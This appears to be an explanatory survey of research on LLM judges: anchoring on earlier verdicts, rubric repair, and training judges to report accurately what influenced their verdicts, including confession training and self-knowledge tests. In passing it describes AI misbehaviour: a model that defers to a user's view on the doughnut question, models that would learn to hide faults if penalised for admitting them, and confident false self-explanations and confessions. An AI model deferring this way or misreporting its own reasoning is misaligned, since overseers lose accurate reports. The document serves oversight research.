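A second judge can see the case alone, the case with the first verdict, or the case with the verdict and its reasons. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing the verdict by having GPT-4.1 rejudge 441 cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. A small classifier had already given each case one of three labels and was right on 219.

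Without the first label, GPT-4.1 fixed 48 of the 222 wrong verdicts (21.6%). When a record of the earlier attempt included the wrong label, it fixed only 25 (11.3%). For the cases the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers put a wrong label in the record. GPT-4.1 got 167 of these cases right without a label, but switched to the wrong label in 17 of those (10.2%) when the record included it.

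This shows that a label influences the second judge, but it exaggerates the harm of showing one. In real use, the record would contain the right label for those 219 cases, which would probably help GPT-4.1 keep them right, though the experiment did not test that.

The second judge was not an improvement with the label hidden either. Combining the two groups gives the net effect of replacing every first verdict with GPT-4.1's.

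| Prompt, with no first label shown | Wrong verdicts fixed | Right verdicts broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48 | 52 | −4 |
| With an instruction to analyse each criterion first | 82 | 70 | +12 |
| With a warning to disregard earlier scores | 66 | 56 | +10 |

All three net changes are small enough to be due to chance. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 would reduce errors only in a set where fewer than 48% of the first verdicts were right, so an operator would need a way to flag verdicts that are mostly wrong before using it to overrule the classifier.

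A warning only partly replaces hiding the label. GPT-4.1 corrected 11.3% of the 222 wrong verdicts with the label in view, 22.5% when it was also told to disregard earlier scores, and 29.7% with the same warning but no label. Warnings can also increase false alarms. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges that checked whether documents were up to date and had come to rely on a supplied record. Measures such as warning that the record was incomplete led three judges to catch most of the errors they had stopped catching, but their false alarms returned as well.

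When the first judge's reasons are wrong, they can do more harm than its label. Ni also used 300 questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven tests. A note giving a wrong answer and a persuasive false argument raised the model's error rate from about 1% to 67% when placed before the question, and to 40% when placed after the options. When the note included the argument, attributing it to an authority instead of another participant added about 25 points to the error rate. An overseer who has to pass on the first judge's reasons should put them after the case and leave out who wrote them. It is safer to record the second judge's own verdict before showing it any reasons.

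Using a different model may also help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, combined one fresh review by Claude with one by GPT-5.4 and found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. These figures also leave out the false alarms that a second reviewer adds, which someone has to check.

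### Repairing the rubric

When many wrong verdicts share a cause, re-judging them one by one doesn't fix the cause. An overseer who reads the rationales together may find that a judge keeps misreading the same rule. Human labels can show what the rule should have been, but most sets of labels don't include reasons.

*Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) uses a language model to reconstruct the missing reasons behind human ratings. The model reads the annotators' guidelines and an item such as a short story, reasons about the item, and gives a rating. The researchers repeat this 16 times and keep the first reasoning that ends in the human rating.

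They used the results in two ways. First, they trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to write such reasoning and then a rating. They measured its agreement with people by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over eight tasks, τ rose from 0.197 to 0.281. Training on the ratings alone gave 0.191, so the improvement came from the reasoning. The method failed on one task, rating how engaging stories are, where τ fell from 0.275 to 0.048.

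The second use was to rewrite the guidelines for models that an operator cannot retrain. A model summarized ten pieces of reasoning for each rating level into step-by-step instructions. It then extracted short criticisms from another 50 pieces for each level and wrote a new rubric from the most typical criticisms. With the new guidelines, the average τ for four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, rose from 0.316 to 0.361, and the models agreed more with each other.

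In one example, people had rated a story's complexity 2 out of 5. The original guidelines described the lowest rating only as a very simple story with no elaborate elements. Claude gave the story a 1 because it lacked structure, and DeepSeek gave it a 3 because its surreal, disjointed passages seemed complex. Under the new guidelines, judges had to list the story's elements and then consider whether the author had developed and connected them. Both models then gave it a 2.

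### Why reconstructed reasons can help

Zhang and colleagues also tried post-commitment explanations. They showed a model the human rating and then asked how someone could have arrived at it. They kept an explanation only if another model could recover the rating from the explanation alone. The table shows τ for guidelines based on each kind of text.

| Task | Original guidelines | Reasoning before the rating | Explanations after the rating |
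|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging a story is | 0.303 | 0.380 | 0.330 |
| Whether a chatbot response is correct | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.376 |
| Whether a summary is consistent with its source | 0.166 | 0.188 | 0.172 |

Explanations written after the rating helped on all three tasks, but on two of the tasks they helped less than reasoning written before the rating. On chatbot responses, the judges ordered the responses slightly better, but their scores were further from the human ones, with the average squared error rising from 1.92 to 2.28.

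None of these texts records what the annotators thought. For several tasks, the target was the median of several people's ratings, so there was no single line of thought to recover. Matching the human rating is also weak evidence of similar reasoning. A program that picked one of five ratings at random would match at least once in 16 tries with probability

1 − (4/5)¹⁶ ≈ 97%

The reconstructed reasons help because they link features of a text to the rating that people gave it. A teacher can work out from marked essays what separates a 3 from a 4, and mark new essays consistently, without knowing what the original examiner was thinking. One invented reason does little damage, because the new rubric uses only points that recur across many examples. The researchers then test whether the rubric helps judges agree more closely with people on new items, and this test does not depend on the reasons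 being a true account of what the original raters thought.

The same test can score a rubric higher for preserving a bias. If annotators preferred longer stories, a model reconstructing their reasons might cite richer development instead. A judge using the resulting rubric would agree with the annotators more often, and the preference for length would be harder to see. The operator still has to change the length of some texts and check whether the ratings change.

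A new rubric can also get cases wrong that the old one got right. Before adopting it, the operator should run both versions on a labelled sample that includes cases the old rubric got right and cases it got wrong, and count how many verdicts change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The sample should leave out the cases whose rationales suggested the change, because a rule written to fix those cases will look better on them than on new ones.

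## Training systems to explain their verdicts more accurately

An operator can train a judge to explain its decisions more accurately by first measuring what affects its verdicts, then training it to report those findings. For example, if a verdict reverses when the author's name is removed, the operator can train the judge to report that. Rationales written by people or other models are poor training material for this because they describe someone else's reasoning.

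Even strong models report such facts badly without training. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a school arithmetic problem that both solved correctly, answering 623. A short misleading addition to the prompt changed the answer to 622 in 9 of 10 runs for GPT-5.5 and in all 10 for Gemini. When the researchers showed each model the addition and asked whether it would change the answer, both said it would not.

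### Turning an experiment into a training example

To make a training example, the operator runs the system on an input, removes one detail and runs it again. The question q is how the verdict would change without that detail, and the measured outcome is the correct answer e. Training then minimises

−log p(e | q)

so that the system becomes more likely to give the measured answer. Nobody has to decide which reasons sound good, and the label is right even when the real influence is embarrassing. But each label covers only the detail that the operator removed.

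*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". Qwen3-8B had to report whether its answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. It got both parts right in 8.9% of cases before training and 83.4% afterwards. The untrained model nearly always predicted no change. It therefore correctly predicted its answer without the hint in 96.4% of cases where the answer stayed the same, but in only 10.3% of cases where it changed.

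The same method works for facts about a model's internals. Li and colleagues copied activations from one run into another and trained Qwen3-8B to predict the effect on its output. The share of exact predictions rose from 5.0% to 64.0%.

Raw accuracy can exaggerate such results. If a judge's verdict changes in only 5% of cases, a judge that always predicts "no change" will be right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that ignores the individual case. By this measure, reinforcement learning improved three families of models, and some of the improvement transferred to kinds of questions left out of the training. Training the models to imitate correct answers did not transfer reliably.

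### Keeping the reports up to date

Training a judge to explain itself can also change its verdicts. The labels then describe the judge as it was before training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, reduced this drift by adding a penalty:

loss = −log p(e | q) + λ · KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

Here p₀ is the original model, p is the model in training, and KL measures how much their probabilities for an output y differ. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

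The verdicts still changed somewhat, and the explanations changed with them. Where the old and new behavior required different explanations, the trained Qwen3-8B's explanations matched its new behavior in 79% of cases for questions with hints, 82% for judgments of personal conflicts described on Reddit, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behavior better.

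The researchers also taught the model answers to nonsense questions that it could not have seen before, without giving it example explanations for them. It correctly reported the effect of hints on 90.5% of these questions. So an operator who regularly updates a guard classifier might not need new explanation labels after every update, although each update still needs a test.

These reports may be predictions rather than accounts of how a hint influenced the answer. The model could work out what it would answer without the hint and compare that with its actual answer. Such a prediction would automatically reflect changes in the model's behavior and would be useful to an overseer, but it would not explain why the hint mattered.

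The labels do not have to be perfect. When Guo and colleagues replaced some correct labels with random wrong ones, coupling held with 70% of the labels correct but broke down at 60%. It also held when all the labels came from a Llama model whose correct explanations matched Qwen's in only 53% of cases, though accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Llama's errors about Qwen were systematic, so the kind of error apparently matters as well as the number. Each model in these experiments learned a single narrow task, so it is uncertain whether coupling would hold for a judge with many criteria.

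### Planted cues and ordinary questions

The same idea can improve reasons written before a verdict. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had an observer model read another model's reasoning and predict that model's answer to a changed question. If the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to make its behavior predictable. Training then made the rewritten reasoning more likely and the original less likely.

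In one case, a user asked whether it was wrong to have eaten her husband's last doughnut, and added that she thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion in its reasoning but did not give it as a reason, and answered no. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but wrote that it would adjust its response to match her view, and again answered no. The model was no less deferential after training, but a reader could now see the deference and discount the verdict.

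On natural language inference questions with planted cues, training raised the share of cue-changed answers that the observer detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts report a gain of 35 points for planted cues but only 2 points for ordinary questions. These gains aren't directly comparable, because the first combines the detection rate with the false-alarm rate and the second is plain accuracy, but the difference is still large. On two of the four sets of ordinary questions, the gain came from more predictable answers, not from better reasoning.

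The training also worked poorly for cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. The combined score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. A judge trained to report that a flattering label influenced its verdict might therefore fail to report the influence of a disparaging one. An operator should include both kinds of cue in the training and the test.

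### Finding facts about ordinary behavior

Planted cues are convenient because the experimenter knows where to look. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that looks for the causes of behavior in ordinary conversations:

1. **Sample:** run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each.
2. **Screen:** have another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, pick out unexpected behavior.
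3. **Investigate:** have an agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how often the behavior recurs.
4. **Verify:** have a separate judge check whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The agent tried several edits.

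| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with the names "max" and "min" | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Only "max" changed, to "a" | about 17% |
| Only "min" changed, to "offset" | about 7% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | about 57% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what each number does | about 73% |
| Function shown without the surrounding code | about 93% |

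The two names together misled the model by suggesting the limits of a range. A vaguer explanation, such as careless arithmetic, would not have predicted that changing the names would nearly remove the error. Each investigation cost about one or two dollars.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 questions about its own behavior, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368 about its own. Both models improved on new conversations, including some from an automated testing tool that had supplied no training data. They predicted the effects of edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations.

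The training also carried over to planted cues, though unevenly. For answers that agreed with a cue, the table gives the share where the model reported that removing the cue would change its answer.

| Model and cue | Cue had changed the answer: before → after training | Cue had made no difference: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam-question cues | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
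| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam-question cues | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Suppose that 1,000 of a judge's verdicts agree with a cue and that the cue caused 50 of them. At the smaller model's rates for user opinions, the judge would flag 41 of those 50 and about 86 of the other 950. At its rates for exam questions, the judge would flag about 42 of the 50 and about 504 of the others, so its flags would be of little use to a reviewer. The larger model would raise few false alarms but miss more than half of the affected verdicts. Before relying on the reports, an operator has to measure how often the judge flags affected verdicts and how often it flags unaffected ones, for each kind of cue.

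### Specific questions and open explanations

Karvonen and colleagues also used the explanations from the investigations to train the models to answer open-ended questions about why they had behaved as they did, but this worked less well. When observers used the trained models' explanations to predict the effects of prompt edits, the explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

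The smaller model also learned to attribute its answer to the user's opinion about equally often whether or not the opinion had mattered. It did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of those where it had not, up from 1% in both before training. A test that counted only acknowledgments of real influences would have shown an improvement from 1% to 84% and missed the increase in false attributions.

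Earlier work by Mayne and colleagues found that untrained models' explanations helped observers, but the base models' explanations gave no benefit on the CHIVE cases, even before training. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the tasks, since the earlier work covered decisions about short lists of personal features, while CHIVE selects surprising behavior in long conversations.

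An overseer will therefore do better to ask a trained judge about a particular detail than about its reasons in general. Someone still has to think of the detail, though an open-ended explanation can suggest candidates. Rerunning the judge without the detail is still more reliable than asking it to predict the result, so the prediction is mainly useful for screening when there are too many cases to rerun.

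### Tools that read activations

Instead of training a model to explain its verdicts, an operator could try to read their causes from its activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for interpreting activations, and none improved Claude Opus 4.8's predictions of how prompt edits would affect Gemma 3 27B. One tool answers questions about activations, another describes them in prose, and the third breaks them into labelled features. Claude's AUC was 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, the prose descriptions lowered the AUC from 0.793 to 0.654.

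The tools usually detected both the relevant detail and the behavior, but not the link between them. The prose descriptions stated that the detail caused the behavior for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behavior. In one case, Gemma had entered a streamer's name, "xqc", that the user never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

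These tools have helped auditors find behavior that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Such training can leave traces of a concept that stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas an ordinary phrase in the prompt doesn't stand out when it is the cause. The researchers also barred the predictors from changing the activations, so the result is not evidence against steering.

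### Confessions after the answer

A model can also learn to report its own misconduct. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's work on confessions, in which Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a separate report after the main answer. The reward for an honest confession did not depend on how well the model had done the task. If models were penalized for admitting faults, they would learn to hide them. The models seldom failed to confess when they had misbehaved.

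For example, a judge might confess that it had not checked a quotation, and the overseer could then check it. The method depends on a grader that can recognize an honest confession during training. The grader can do this when the record shows that a check was skipped, but it may not be able to detect whether an author's name influenced a preference.

A low rate of missed misconduct also does not show how often a model confesses to things it did not do. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers questioned models trained on the outputs of 14 other models, each of which had a planted fault. The confession rate varied greatly with the fault and the wording of the question. A control model trained on a harmless model's outputs also produced a specific, alarming confession, but it matched none of the planted faults, and the question had largely determined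 its details. These confessions came from prompting, not from the training that Joglekar and colleagues used, but operators should still copy the control by asking a judge the same question about cases where nothing went wrong.

Training a model to confess may also change its ordinary answers, because both use the same weights. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model answers. An operator who has already validated a judge could then add explanations without validating its verdicts again.

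### Whether a system knows itself better than an outsider

If a judge has privileged access to its own workings, its explanations could contain information that no outside observer could get from its inputs and outputs. If it lacks that access, the operator could have a stronger model write the explanations instead.

Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. Observers predicted the original model's behavior better from its own explanations than from the replacements, by 1.7 to 4.3 points in normalized gain. The advantage held even when the other models were stronger.

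However, the substitute explanations came from models that had answered the question themselves, not from observers who had studied the original model. Two models can reach the same answer by weighting different features, and each will tend to mention the features it weights most heavily. This could produce a gap even if neither model inspected its own workings. Most of the models could also draw on their hidden reasoning. The Gemma models, which had none, showed the smallest advantage, 1.7 points.

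Karvonen and colleagues gave the outsider much more information. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical sets of 23,944 claims about Qwen's behavior, then did the same with claims about Llama's. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model predicted it. Li and colleagues had found a large advantage for self-prediction with the same two models. After both had trained on how hints affected Qwen, Qwen predicted the exact outcome in 83.4% of cases and Llama in 58.1%.

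The difference may lie in the variety of the tasks. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model first has to learn how the target generally behaves, and that their diverse examples may not have been enough for it to learn more than that. They also suggest that the advantage may be fragile. Zeng and colleagues got mixed results too. Qwen could predict the effect of edits on Llama better than Llama could, but one other pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction.

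An outsider with good records of a model's behavior can predict that behavior better than the model itself can. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a history of their own measured behavior and predicted how they would behave in other situations. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. When Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the models' behavior from the same histories, the average correlation was 0.28.

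| Comparison | What the outsider had to go on | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Its own answer to the same question | 1.7 to 4.3 points |
| Li and colleagues, hints | Training on the same facts about the target | 25.3 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Training on the same claims about the target | None found |
| *Strangers to Themselves* | The same record of the target's behavior | None; the outsider did better |

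### Tests that could settle the question

Similarity could also explain the positive results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an argument by Song and colleagues that models predict similar models well, and that every model is most similar to itself. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that when models learned to describe the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B, the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, Llama 3.1 8B itself 76.2, and Qwen 70.3. A fair comparison should therefore include a close relative of the judge, trained on the same evidence. If the relative explains the judge equally well, the judge has no special knowledge of itself.

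A stricter test changes something inside the model without changing the text. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report the activation of a single neuron. After ordinary training, the reports were accurate on normal text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, the reports often didn't change to match. The models had learned to infer the value from other signals that usually accompany it, which the researchers call causal bypass.

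Training on overwritten values largely fixed this and also made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training. The experiment shows that a model can learn to read part of its internal state. But a neuron's activation is much simpler than the basis of a verdict, so the experiment does not show that a judge reads its internal state when it writes a rationale.

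An experimenter could test a judge the same way, by steering its activations to change its verdict on a fixed pair of answers and then asking it whether anything other than the text had influenced the verdict. An observer who saw only the text and the verdict could do little more than guess. If the judge could distinguish steered runs from unsteered ones and identify the direction of the steering, its reports would contain information that the observer lacked.

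Model size may also matter. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained models to make choices on behalf of characters with randomly generated preferences. A 32-billion-parameter model learned to describe those preferences accurately without being trained to report on itself. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well but described the preferences wrongly. Karvonen and colleagues used only 8-billion-parameter models in their comparison, so it would be worth repeating with larger ones. A November review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

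### Reasons written backwards from known answers

Measured facts take a lot of work to collect, but developers often have many questions with correct answers. They can make training data more easily by showing a model a question and its answer and having it write the reasoning that connects them. The result is a post-commitment explanation written as a derivation. The reasoning is sampled from P(r | x, v), but a model that reasons before its verdict has to sample from P(r | x).

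Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly the known answer shapes such reasoning. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning. Probabilistic anchoring is how much easier the answer becomes to predict after reading the reasoning. Trajectory anchoring compares the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in view:

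average over t of [H(rₜ | x, r₁…rₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | x, v, r₁…rₜ₋₁)]

H is the entropy of the model's predictions for the next token. A large difference means the answer guides the writing even if the text never mentions it.

| Instruction to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Also keep the answer hidden until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
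| First outline the steps without their results | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the writer to hide the answer removed a few telltale words but made the reasoning depend more on the answer at each step. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and so keep it in mind, but they did not test whether the model monitors the answer in this way. Outlining the steps first lowered all three scores.

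The researchers then trained models on 100,000 examples of each kind. Qwen3-8B had scored 70.0% on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. It scored 33.3% after training on ordinary backward-written reasoning and 44.2% after training on the best version of the outline method. Much of the fall may come from the training questions, which contained no comparable mathematics, rather than from writing backwards. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have to train on forward reasoning about the same questions and run the same test. They did compare forward and backward reasoning on a test of open-ended requests, where writing backwards did little harm. Models trained on forward reasoning scored 45.2 and those trained on ordinary backward reasoning scored 44.0.

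The risk of training on rationales written to fit a known label depends on whether the system gives its verdict before or after its reasons. A judge that reasons first has no verdict to work from, so such training may teach it to argue confidently for a conclusion it has not yet supported. ConsisGuard has this mismatch because it reasons first but learned from rationales that DeepSeek-R1 wrote with the correct labels in view. A guard that gives its label first avoids the mismatch, but its training rationales all defended correct labels, and it will defend its wrong labels in the same style. Its developer can add training examples in which the supplied label is wrong and the right response is to report that the evidence does not support it.
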